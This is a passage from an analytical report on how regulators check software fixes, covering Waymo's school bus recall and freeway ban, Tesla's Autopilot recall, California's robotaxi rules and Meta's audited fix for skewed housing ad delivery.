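That percentage means little until it's compared with Waymo's share of the driving. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that 2,000 Waymo vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. An ordinary American car covers a little over 200 miles a week. The rough comparison below assumes that Waymo had 150 cars in Austin before the fix and 200 afterwards. It also uses an invented figure of one million for the other cars on the city's roads.

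| Drivers | Violations per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo, before the fix was complete | 10 |
| Waymo, after the fix, to 25 March | 2 |
| Other drivers, from the 6,700 citations | 2 |
| Other drivers, from the district's annual figure | 1 |

Other drivers have two rows because the sources disagree. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that the district now sees a little over 7,000 violations, apparently per year, but the citation count had almost reached that number by late November.

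On these assumptions, Waymo's cars were between four and eleven times worse than human drivers before the fix. Koopman's rough estimate was "perhaps 10x worse". After the fix, the cars were between equal to human drivers and a little over twice as bad. The comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because human drivers do many of their miles on highways where no school bus stops. It is too crude to refute Waymo's claim that the updated cars were better than human drivers, but it doesn't support the claim either.

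Violations per stopped bus would be a much fairer measure. NHTSA has asked Waymo for data on its encounters with stopped buses, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates of violations by human drivers before deciding on the recall. The recall report includes neither set of figures.

There is also a case for holding robotaxis to a higher standard than the average driver. Most of the human drivers in Austin's count made individual mistakes, and a ticket may stop them from doing it again. Koopman cited a repeat rate of only 2% in Austin. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they share any fault in it, and ticketing one car doesn't change how the others drive. However, a good software fix reaches every car within two weeks, which ticketing human drivers could not match.

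### How the recall query works

After most recalls, NHTSA tracks delivery of the fix by counting how many vehicles have been repaired. Waymo had repaired every affected vehicle before it filed the recall, so NHTSA had no remaining repairs to track.

NHTSA opens a recall query when it has reason to doubt that a remedy was adequate or that the recall covered enough vehicles. It can demand records, including those of incidents since the repair, and test repaired vehicles. It may then close the query without action, or press the company to improve the remedy or file another recall. If the company refuses, federal law allows the agency to hold a hearing and order the company to act.

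NHTSA's query into Waymo covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system, which St-Pierre described as nearly three quarters of the vehicles the company owns. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

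Comparing the number of incidents before and after the fix can mislead, because the two periods are very different lengths. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the agency could have gathered incidents for many months afterwards. For example, a hypothetical fleet might have 40 incidents in the ten school weeks before a fix and 50 in the 25 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by half, from four to two.

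NHTSA's statement matches the public counts poorly. Only about a quarter of Austin's known violations came after 17 November. Education Week (2026) reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Even if all nine came after the fix, the two cities would have had 15 incidents after it and 19 before. Either NHTSA left out many of the earlier incidents or it knows of later ones that the public doesn't.

The second explanation seems more likely, because the agency had asked Waymo for incidents it had found through its own monitoring. But the opening document marks both the number of incidents from the manufacturer and the overall number as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The document does list eight citations from Austin ISD, but without the dates needed to compare them with the district's own count.

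There may be good commercial reasons to keep details of Waymo's software private, but it's harder to see why the number of times its cars passed stopped school buses should be private too. Parents in Austin and Atlanta know that "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix, but not how many incidents there were, so the majority could be six out of ten or 60 out of 100.

The outcome of the query could also depend on what Waymo promised to fix. The recall describes one fault, in which a car starts moving to avoid impeding another vehicle. If the later incidents came from remote workers' mistakes or from cars that noticed buses too late, Waymo could argue that the remedy worked and that these are different problems. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) treated the East Oltorf incident as part of the same problem. NHTSA could find the original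 remedy adequate and still seek a new recall for whatever caused the later violations.

### No citations since March

Waymo responded to the query by pointing to "significant improvements" and to having received no citations since March. Part of that period was the summer holiday, and Austin's new school year was due to begin on 17 August (Aldis, 2026, *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*). About 32 weeks passed between the 25 March incident and the opening of the query, and roughly 20 of them were school weeks.

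Twenty weeks is still long enough to be informative. At the previous winter's rate, Austin's cameras would have recorded eight or nine violations in that time. Even if the true rate had been only one every five weeks, the chance of recording none would have been about one in 55. If Waymo's statement is accurate, its cars in Austin almost certainly improved again after March or came across fewer stopped buses.

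The statement is less informative about other cities. Koopman noted that reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a robotaxi pass illegally, because Atlanta lacked cameras like Austin's. Waymo monitors its own fleet, so it could have said that it knew of no illegal passing since March, cited or not.

Waymo told Education Week that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If that means 2,000 a week, there would be 40,000 encounters in 20 school weeks, and no illegal passing in that time would put the rate below about one in 13,000. But using that number requires knowing how many of the encounters involved a bus with its stop arm out, and how many of those buses had a camera.

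A clean record since March would also be weak evidence that the remedy NHTSA is reviewing worked. Waymo finished installing it in November, and its cars passed at least six more of Austin's school buses over the next four months. If the violations then stopped, later changes were probably the reason. Waymo hasn't described those changes publicly. They may include new instructions for remote workers as well as new software, and the company was still testing its cars with the district's buses in March.

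### What happened with Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA has reviewed a software remedy like this before. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, didn't do enough to keep drivers paying attention. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver.

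In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests of those cars. It also noted that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. A month later it told Tesla it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. As with Waymo, telling whether crashes had become rarer would also require the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update.

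Waymo's remedy should be easier to evaluate than Tesla's, which had to change how millions of drivers behaved, because Waymo controls its cars and employs or contracts the people who advise them. NHTSA could run its own tests here too, with its staff choosing the scenes and Austin ISD lending the buses, as the district did in December. It could include trials in which the car asks for remote assistance, to test the workers' answers as well as the software.

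The Tesla query was still open in autumn 2025, about a year and a half after it began. If the Waymo query takes as long, it will run into spring 2028. By then Waymo will probably have replaced the November 2025 software many times, and a finding that it was inadequate would come too late to protect the children who rode Austin's school buses that winter.

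## California's permit rules and the ban on Waymo's freeway driving

NHTSA may not decide until 2028 whether Waymo's school bus remedy was adequate. California's DMV can move much faster, because driverless cars need its permit. On 11 November 2026, six days after three Waymos drove into a closed section of Highway 101, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California.

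California acted under rules it had adopted on 28 April. The rules also require several things that robotaxi companies used to promise. Some of these requirements come from AB 1777, a 2024 state law on how driverless cars deal with police and emergency crews.

### What the companies now have to do

The table lists the main duties in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers robotaxis in commercial service. The first four took effect on 1 July 2026.

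| Duty | What the rule requires | Record that would show compliance | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency line | Pick up within 30 seconds, at any hour when a car is on a public road | Call logs | The company; callers can time their own calls |
| Answer at the car | Connect a responder to remote staff within 30 seconds, through a voice device | Audio logs | The company; police may have body camera footage |
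| Obey an emergency geofence | Tell the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official's message | Times of the message and the instruction, and the cars' positions | The company; the official has only the time of the message |
| Pass on police notices | Send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review | The notice and the date the DMV received it | The company, the DMV and the officer's agency |
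| Report immobilised cars and miles driven | Report every quarter | The reports | The company and the DMV |
| Obey a DMV restriction | Stay within limits on fleet size, place, speed, hours or weather | Trip records | The company and the DMV; for some limits, anyone on the street |

A San Francisco official spent 53 minutes on hold during the 2025 blackout, and Waymo's promises afterward included no target like the 30-second rule for the emergency line. A recorded greeting doesn't satisfy the rule, because the person who picks up must have "situational awareness" of the car. But a company only has to certify that it staffs the line well enough. It doesn't have to send the DMV its answering times, although the DMV can ask for records after an incident.

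A city could check Waymo's phone line by calling it at random times. If Waymo answered all of 100 test calls within 30 seconds, the city could be fairly confident that Waymo misses that target on fewer than 3% of ordinary calls. The result would be little help in predicting how quickly Waymo would answer during the next blackout, when dozens of calls may arrive together. To test that, several dispatchers would have to call at once.

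The geofence rule gives a company two minutes to send the instruction but sets no deadline for the last car to leave. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), its press release on the rules, adds that cars inside the zone must leave and that a company whose cars stay may lose some or all of its permit, "depending on the circumstances of the incident". A company could therefore send its instruction in ten seconds, leave a car boxed in by hoses for 20 minutes, and fairly argue that it had complied.

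Even so, the rule would have settled much of the dispute in Austin after the March 2026 shooting. In California the emergency official sets the zone's area and duration, so a company can't start with a smaller zone. The rule might also have helped prevent a Waymo from blocking an ambulance, which happened about eight minutes after the first 911 call. If Austin had had the rule and its system had sent the geofence within four minutes of that call, Waymo would have had to redirect its cars within six minutes of the call.

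Fire departments have to ask for this service before they can use it. The company then has 30 business days to give officials what they need to send their messages, so a department that asked on 1 July might have waited until mid-August.

The quarterly reports could show how often the cars get stuck, which San Francisco asked in 2023. For commercial fleets, they include the time and place of each immobilisation, and a separate report gives the miles each car drove. The DMV can use both to calculate the number of immobilisations per mile and see whether it falls after a software change. However, the reports will leave out many of the incidents the fire department complained about if they count only cars that someone has to retrieve, as the companies' own figures did in 2023. The deployment rules don't require the DMV to publish the reports or share them with fire departments.

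### Notices from the police

Since July, police officers have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the licence plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. If the officer stops the car, they leave the notice in it or give it to a company representative at the scene, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. A company that misses the deadline for forwarding it can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). If the officer doesn't stop the car, they must send the notice to both the company and the DMV.

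A notice carries no fine under the rules. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the Miami Herald that the department would review the incident, investigate if necessary, and decide what remediation to require. This approach is sensible for a fleet whose cars share software. The notice doesn't record which software the car was running, but the DMV can separately demand that information, video, and a list of similar incidents.

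As of early December 2026, five months after the system began, the California DMV doesn't appear to have published how many notices police had issued or what the DMV had done about them. Companies must report the notices to the DMV, so it should be able to produce a total.

Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because it may rise simply as more officers learn that they can issue notices. Most firefighters can't issue them, since a notice has to come from a peace officer who observes the violation. A fire crew that finds a robotaxi blocking its station doors would need to get the police there before the car drove off.

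### Fines for blocking first responders

*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, October 2026) reports that the state will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The penalty is probably part of the September legislation that lets cities and counties act from July 2028.

Thirty minutes is a long time at an emergency. In Austin, crews removed all the critically injured victims within 24 minutes, so a car could have blocked ambulances for that whole period without reaching the 30-minute limit. The fine also would not have applied to most of San Francisco's complaints, such as the one about Truck 5 waiting 30 seconds to raise its ladder. It might have applied to two incidents, the 45-minute obstruction of a side street in August 2023 and the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the blackout.

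A high threshold is defensible because it reserves fines for companies that have plainly failed to respond and avoids arguments in court about whether a car was in the way for two minutes or three. The DMV can still act on the shorter cases. But the result would depend heavily on whether timing starts with the first call to the company, which the fire department will have on record, or when the car stops, for which the company will have the better evidence.

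Critics also object that fines are too small to change how a large company behaves, and Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco offer some support. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) put the company's fines at nearly $1 million since January 2025, or roughly $120 a ticket. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from the cars' mistakes.

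Waymo was also carrying far more people by then, so tickets per trip may have risen much less, or even fallen. Still, fines of this size haven't stopped the violations. An occasional $120 fine may be cheaper for Waymo than making a passenger walk to a legal stopping place.

The DMV's power to restrict a permit addresses this objection better than a larger fine would. A company loses business every day that a restriction lasts, and it can end the loss by fixing the problem. In 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the new rules, the DMV can order a cut like that, with immediate effect if it finds an "imminent hazard".

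### How long an interim remedy can last

An interim remedy is a temporary restriction or patch that an operator uses until the full remedy exists. Waymo used interim remedies in two 2026 recalls. It restricted service in severe weather after its cars drove into flooded streets (recall 26E026), and it restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones (recall 26E035).

Federal law sets no general deadline for the full remedy. A company must repair vehicles within a "reasonable time", and the law presumes it has taken too long if it hasn't properly repaired a car within 60 days of the owner bringing it in. That presumption helps a driver waiting for a dealer to get a part, but it does little here because Waymo owns the cars and no customer brings them in. In practice, Waymo can take as long as it needs unless NHTSA finds a risk of serious injury or death and orders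 it to speed up.

A long wait is tolerable if the restriction works, but the restriction on driving in severe weather is hard for outsiders to check because Waymo decides which weather is severe. In the San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026, it kept a reduced fleet running until after one of its cars had stopped at the floodwater on Oak Street. Without a published threshold, such as a rate of rainfall, nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept to its restriction that morning. A ban on freeway driving is much easier to check, because anyone who sees an empty Waymo on the freeway can tell that Waymo has broken it.

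An operator also has to decide when to lift an interim restriction. If it does so on the day it installs new software, it has shown only that it delivered the fix. Waiting for proof that the fix works is safer, but the operator can gather little evidence about freeway driving while its cars stay off freeways. It can gather more by having test drivers take the cars back to the same roads and intervene when something goes wrong.

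### How Waymo's cars returned to the freeway

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides that month. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

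Potter wrote that Waymo resumed the service "later in the year". The company doesn't appear to have published the date or the evidence it used to decide the cars were ready. The cars were back on the freeway by 5 November, when three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

In a second incident, which the DMV dated to the following day, a Waymo tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) gives the date as Tuesday 10 November, which may be when the video spread.

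The Highway 101 incident looks like a promised fix that failed, and the DMV treated it as one. Groveman said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). But that doesn't show which fix failed. Waymo may have finished the recall's software and installed it on the three cars, and the full remedy wasn't good enough. It may instead have resumed service with a partial fix while still developing the rest. The cars could also have misread this closure for a reason unrelated to the faults in May.

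Waymo could clear this up by disclosing which software the three cars were running and when it completed the recall's remedy. The DMV can demand both. The answer affects what Waymo should do next. It needs a better rule for ending restrictions if it brought the cars back too early, but it needs to revise the software if the completed remedy failed.

Comparing the "more than a dozen" incursions in the recall report with the three in November doesn't show that the cars had improved. The three cars entered the same closure, so their mistakes weren't independent, and it would be just as fair to count them as one failure. Some of the earlier incursions may have come in groups too. Exposure had also changed, because by November Waymo offered freeway rides in Miami and Austin as well as its original three areas. A useful rate would be the share of freeway closures on the cars' routes that at least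 one car entered.

The DMV didn't need to know that rate before it acted. The incursions had recurred after a fix, in places where people work on foot close to moving traffic, so a single mistake could kill someone.

### The terms of the DMV's order

The DMV imposed the restriction on 11 November and confirmed it publicly on 17 November. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction changed two of Waymo's permits, the one for commercial service and the one for driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, and it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

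Groveman attributed the restriction to "recurring incursions" into construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". It will last until Waymo shows the department that it "has taken effective corrective actions". Potter reported that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has set no timetable.

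The word "effective" makes this condition stricter than the rules. Under the rules, a company must stop until the DMV has verified that the company "has described how the deficiencies" have been addressed. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. An easily satisfied official might accept a confident description of new software. In Waymo's case, the DMV has publicly asked for a fix that works, although it hasn't said what failure rate would be low enough.

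Waymo could have requested a hearing to challenge the order but doesn't appear to have done so. A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Waymo said it was working with the DMV "diligently and responsibly" to resume freeway driving, and pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

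Waymo also went further than the order required by pausing freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these cities among the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides. The wider pause was the right response to a fault in shared software, since a car that can't recognise a closure in Burlingame may well miss one in Phoenix. But the pause outside California is voluntary, so Waymo can end it without showing its evidence to the DMV.

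Potter also quoted Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They may have been rare relative to the miles the cars drove on freeways, but "isolated" is a strange word for a problem that led the company to stop freeway rides twice in one year and had already caused a recall.

The DMV could probably have demanded evidence sooner. A company must send the DMV a copy of any safety recall report the day it files the report with NHTSA, so the DMV should have known about the earlier incursions in June. The rules also let the DMV immediately restrict cars under an open federal recall of their driving system. It could have told Waymo then that the cars would need its approval to return to the freeway.

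State regulators had another chance to ask about the problem that summer. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, both of which the DMV had already approved. Regulators have the most influence when a company wants their approval, so they could require it to report how well its open recalls are working before they approve each expansion.

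### Whether the ban could cost lives

The best argument against the ban is that Waymo's cars have a good crash record. The company claims they have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. If a ban moves people from safer cars into more dangerous ones, it could cause more injuries than it prevents.

The size of that effect depends on how people travel instead. As an invented example, suppose human drivers injure someone once every million freeway miles and Waymo's cars once every five million. If the ban moved five million miles a month to human drivers, there would be about four more injury crashes each month. If most riders stayed in Waymos and took surface streets instead, the main drawback might be longer trips. The DMV would have to weigh either result against the chance of a Waymo hitting a road crew.

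Waymo's overall crash record is also weak evidence about that chance. The company had offered freeway rides for only about a year, so most of the miles behind its figures probably come from city streets. A car can be excellent at avoiding cyclists and still fail to interpret a line of cones correctly at 60 mph. The record is a good reason to keep the ban narrow, and the DMV did leave surface streets open. The DMV could have narrowed the ban further by allowing daytime freeway driving if the closures were mostly at night, but Waymo would then have had to show that it could reliably avoid the daytime ones.

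California's rules set time limits for answering calls and sending instructions, but mostly leave the design of the software to the company. That matters to critics of regulation, who also worry that fixed rules will slow down a technology that is changing quickly. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, calling the rules a "clear, workable path". Waymo was more reserved, saying in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) that it was reviewing the final rules and appreciated the chance to help inform them.

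Companies may have more reason to complain about what the rules leave undefined. The DMV can refuse or revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", but the law blog Inside Global Tech pointed out that the rules don't define the term. This lets the department deal with problems nobody predicted. It also means Waymo can't know in advance how much evidence will end the freeway ban, and the public won't know whether the DMV asked for enough.

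In August, the Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, announced a lawsuit to repeal the part of California's rules that allows tests of driverless heavy trucks. They argue that the DMV adopted it through a flawed process and should have studied the consequences first. The union has jobs to protect, but its concern about freeways is plausible, because a loaded truck that entered a closure like the one in Burlingame could do far more damage than a robotaxi.

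### What would prove that the fix works

A company must normally test for at least 25,000 miles to add a new type of road to its permit. It must also submit an updated safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe. To return to a road after a ban, a company has to submit data, but the rules set no minimum. Waymo could therefore face weaker formal requirements for returning to the freeway than a competitor would for starting there.

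Miles are a poor measure because a car can drive thousands of them without meeting a closure. The DMV could ask for a set number of closures instead. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would have to handle 3,000 varied closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000. If 20 test cars each met five closures a night, they would reach 3,000 in a month. But 20 cars passing the same closure would be closer to one test than to 20, so Waymo would need many different sites, and the testing might take a few months instead of one.

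With specialists behind the wheel, Waymo could test its cars near freeway lane closures without putting road crews at much risk. It would have to count every time a car entered a closure and every time a specialist took over to prevent it. Otherwise a careful specialist could make poor software look perfect. The state's highway agency knows where it has closed lanes, so the DMV could compare those locations with the test cars' routes to make sure that Waymo hadn't left out the difficult sites.

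By early December 2026, the DMV hadn't announced an end to the restriction, and Waymo hadn't publicly described a new fix for construction zones. If the cars return, the DMV could publish the number of closures they passed in testing and the number of times a specialist had to step in. Road workers would then have more information than they had in the autumn, when the cars came back and nobody had told the workers why it was safe.

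## Meta's housing advertisements: a fix with a numerical target and an outside reviewer

California's DMV told Waymo to prove that its freeway fix works, but hasn't said what failure rate would be low enough. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a much more specific promise in January 2023. It agreed with the US Department of Justice on how far the audience for a housing advertisement could differ from the people eligible to see it, what percentage of advertisements had to stay within that limit, and by what dates. An outside firm would check the results every four months, and a federal court could enforce the agreement.

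### How housing advertisements reached skewed audiences

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, for example all adults within 20 miles of a block of flats. If the budget is too small to reach them all, Meta's delivery system shows the ad to the people it predicts will find it most relevant. The government's complaint alleged that these predictions relied partly on information related to users' sex and race, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. A landlord who asked for everyone nearby could therefore reach mostly men, or mostly white people, without knowing it.

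A fire crew can see a robotaxi in front of its engine, but people who aren't shown an ad don't know they missed it, so a complaint log would be almost useless here. Researchers found the skew by buying ads themselves. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit a team led by Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski with the first method for separating the platform's choices from the advertiser's. That team ran pairs of ads with the same targeting and compared who saw them.

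Facebook had made promises about discriminatory advertising before. After ProPublica reported on the problem in 2016, the company quickly promised a system to catch and review suspect ads. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, it limited the targeting options for housing ads and modified a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook delivered that fix, but Sapiezynski and others later tested the modified tool and still found demographic bias, as Imana and colleagues recount.

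### The 2022 settlement

The U.S. Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the suit as its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the act. The department filed a settlement the same day, and a judge approved it on 27 June. Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed but trivial for a company of its size.

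Meta also agreed to stop using the modified audience tool for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would bring an ad's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave the two sides until the end of the year to agree on numerical targets. Without an agreement, the whole settlement would have lapsed and the dispute would have resumed. They agreed on the targets on 9 January 2023, after a short extension.

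In the meantime, Meta had to report to the department every month on how the system was performing in tests. This arrangement was a sensible way to avoid an impossible target, but it also means the targets probably reflect what Meta's system could achieve, which may be less than what would be fair to people looking for homes.

The government released its existing claims against Meta on the day Meta put the system into operation. Meta therefore received this benefit for launching the system, more than five months before the reviewer first reported on whether the system was meeting its targets. The department kept the right to enforce those targets.

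### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system counts impressions, meaning displays of an ad on someone's screen. It works in four steps, which it repeats while the ad is running:

1. **Work out who could have seen the ad.** The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to how many ads they saw.
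2. **Check who did see it.** The actual audience is everyone in the eligible audience to whom Meta has shown this ad. The system adds up the ad's impressions for each group.
3. **Measure the gap.** The settlement calls this the variance. It is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible impressions and its share of this ad's impressions.
4. **Adjust the bids.** The system makes the ad more likely to appear to some users and less likely to appear to others.

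Suppose a landlord's ad has an eligible audience of 5,000 women and 5,000 men. The women saw an average of 120 ads each in the past month and the men saw 80, so women account for 60% of the eligible impressions. The landlord's ad has had 2,000 impressions so far, 900 of them to women and 1,100 to men.

| Group | Share of eligible impressions | Share of this ad's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
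| Women | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Men | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

The gap is half of 15 + 15, or 15%. Removing it would require moving the same share of impressions, 300 of the 2,000, from men to women. Moving 100 would reduce the gap to 10%, the looser of the settlement's two limits.

For race, the calculation uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. A limit on the total gap does little to protect a small group. If Black users account for 8% of the eligible impressions and the ad reaches none of them, the gap can be as low as 8%, and the ad would pass the 10% limit. It would fail the stricter 5% limit, but the settlement let many ads exceed that limit.

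The bids matter because ads compete in an auction each time Meta has a space to fill. Imana and colleagues give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user. VRS applies a multiplier that raises or lowers that bid. The part of the system that decides whether to raise or lower it receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not the user's sex or race. Meta has trained it on past data to predict which choice will narrow the gap.

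Users state their own sex in their profiles, but Meta doesn't record their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's postal area. Meta assigns the person to the most probable group, using a threshold of 50%. A Black woman named Smith who lives in a mostly white suburb would probably count as white. An ad can therefore look more balanced by estimated race than it really is.

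Meta also adds random noise to the race totals to prevent anyone from working out its estimate of a particular person's race. Imana and colleagues question this, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can run the same public method. Meta's caution is understandable given how many people it holds data on, but the noise makes its figures harder for outsiders to check.

### The targets and the reported results

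The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed at the December level. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which were the vast majority of housing ads, the table gives the percentage that had to fall within each gap. These percentages come from the letter that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent to the court. The last column comes from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the reviewer's fifth report.

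| Permitted gap | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a second, slightly lower set of targets, which covered all ads with at least 300 impressions. For example, 83.8% of these ads were within 10% for estimated race, against a target of 80.1%. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions had no target.

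By this measure, Meta comfortably kept its promise, but the targets still allowed a good deal of skew. About one in seven of the larger ads had a racial gap above 10%, and nearly a third had one above 5%.

The letter to the court didn't include the share of ads that would have met the limits without VRS. If 80% had already been within 10% for race, reaching 81% would have been a tiny improvement. Meeting the target therefore showed that the ads had reached an agreed standard, but not how much VRS had contributed.

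### Who checked the numbers

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees. The department had to consent, and the court would have chosen if the two sides had disagreed. Neither side could propose a firm that had already worked for it on this dispute, and a candidate had to disclose any other work for either side in the past five years. These protections are reasonable, but a firm still has some reason to stay on good terms with the client that pays it.

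A bigger limitation was the data Guidehouse could see. For each ad, Meta gave it the number of impressions by group and the gap that Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the gaps, and its percentages matched Meta's exactly. It also created an artificial dataset with ten million combinations of surnames and postal areas to check how Meta sampled users, estimated race and calculated the gap.

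Those checks could catch mistakes in Meta's arithmetic or methods. But Guidehouse had no records of individual impressions and, as Imana and colleagues point out, ran no test ads, so it could do little to confirm that a real ad reached the people Meta said it reached. It also received no information about what advertisers paid.

Guidehouse tested some of its doubts. Meta leaves an impression out of the race calculation when it can't place the person in a postal area, and out of the sex calculation when the profile doesn't state male or female. Its samples of the eligible audience were also sometimes smaller than intended. Guidehouse counted all the seriously affected ads as failures to see whether Meta would still pass. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, the share within 10% for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, so these problems couldn't have changed the verdict.

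Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold used to estimate race, but accepted it because other researchers, companies and regulators use the same threshold. Common use makes the choice defensible, but it doesn't show how often the estimates are right.

### What the court could have done

The settlement had no automatic fine for missing a target. Meta would have had to explain the likely cause and how it would meet the target in the next four-month period. After two missed periods in a row, either side could have started the formal dispute process, which gave them at least 60 days to talk before the department could take an alleged violation to the judge. Roughly ten months of below-target delivery could have passed by then.

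The judge could then have imposed "any remedy authorized by law or equity" and settled arguments about what data Guidehouse needed. Nobody had nearly as much power over Waymo's promises after the San Francisco blackout. The department doesn't appear to have needed that power. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the reviewer had verified its compliance, and called the result "another step to help advance fairness and equity in our ads system".

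### What happened when outsiders bought ads

Imana and colleagues ran a test that Guidehouse hadn't. They bought each of six ads twice, declaring one copy as a housing ad to switch VRS on and leaving the other undeclared. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. They were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, chosen because their audiences were likely to be skewed without VRS.

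Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta reports the region of the people who see an ad but not their race. So for the race tests, the researchers picked only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their region.

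They ran each of the six ads on three audiences for sex and three for race, making 36 pairs. Without VRS, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. The gap by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS, so VRS had less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the VRS ads, 42% Black and 58% white, as their baseline. This weakens the results, because VRS ads would be close to their own average even if the system steered all of them to the wrong mix. But the researchers also estimated that 43% of the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts were Black. This is close to the 42% baseline, which suggests that VRS's target was roughly the right mix.

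This is good evidence that the fix worked as the settlement defined it. It came from people Meta hadn't chosen or paid, who compared results with the system on and off.

### Whether more people saw the ads

In the same tests, an ad with VRS on reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. These differences would also include the effect of any other special treatment that Meta gives housing ads.

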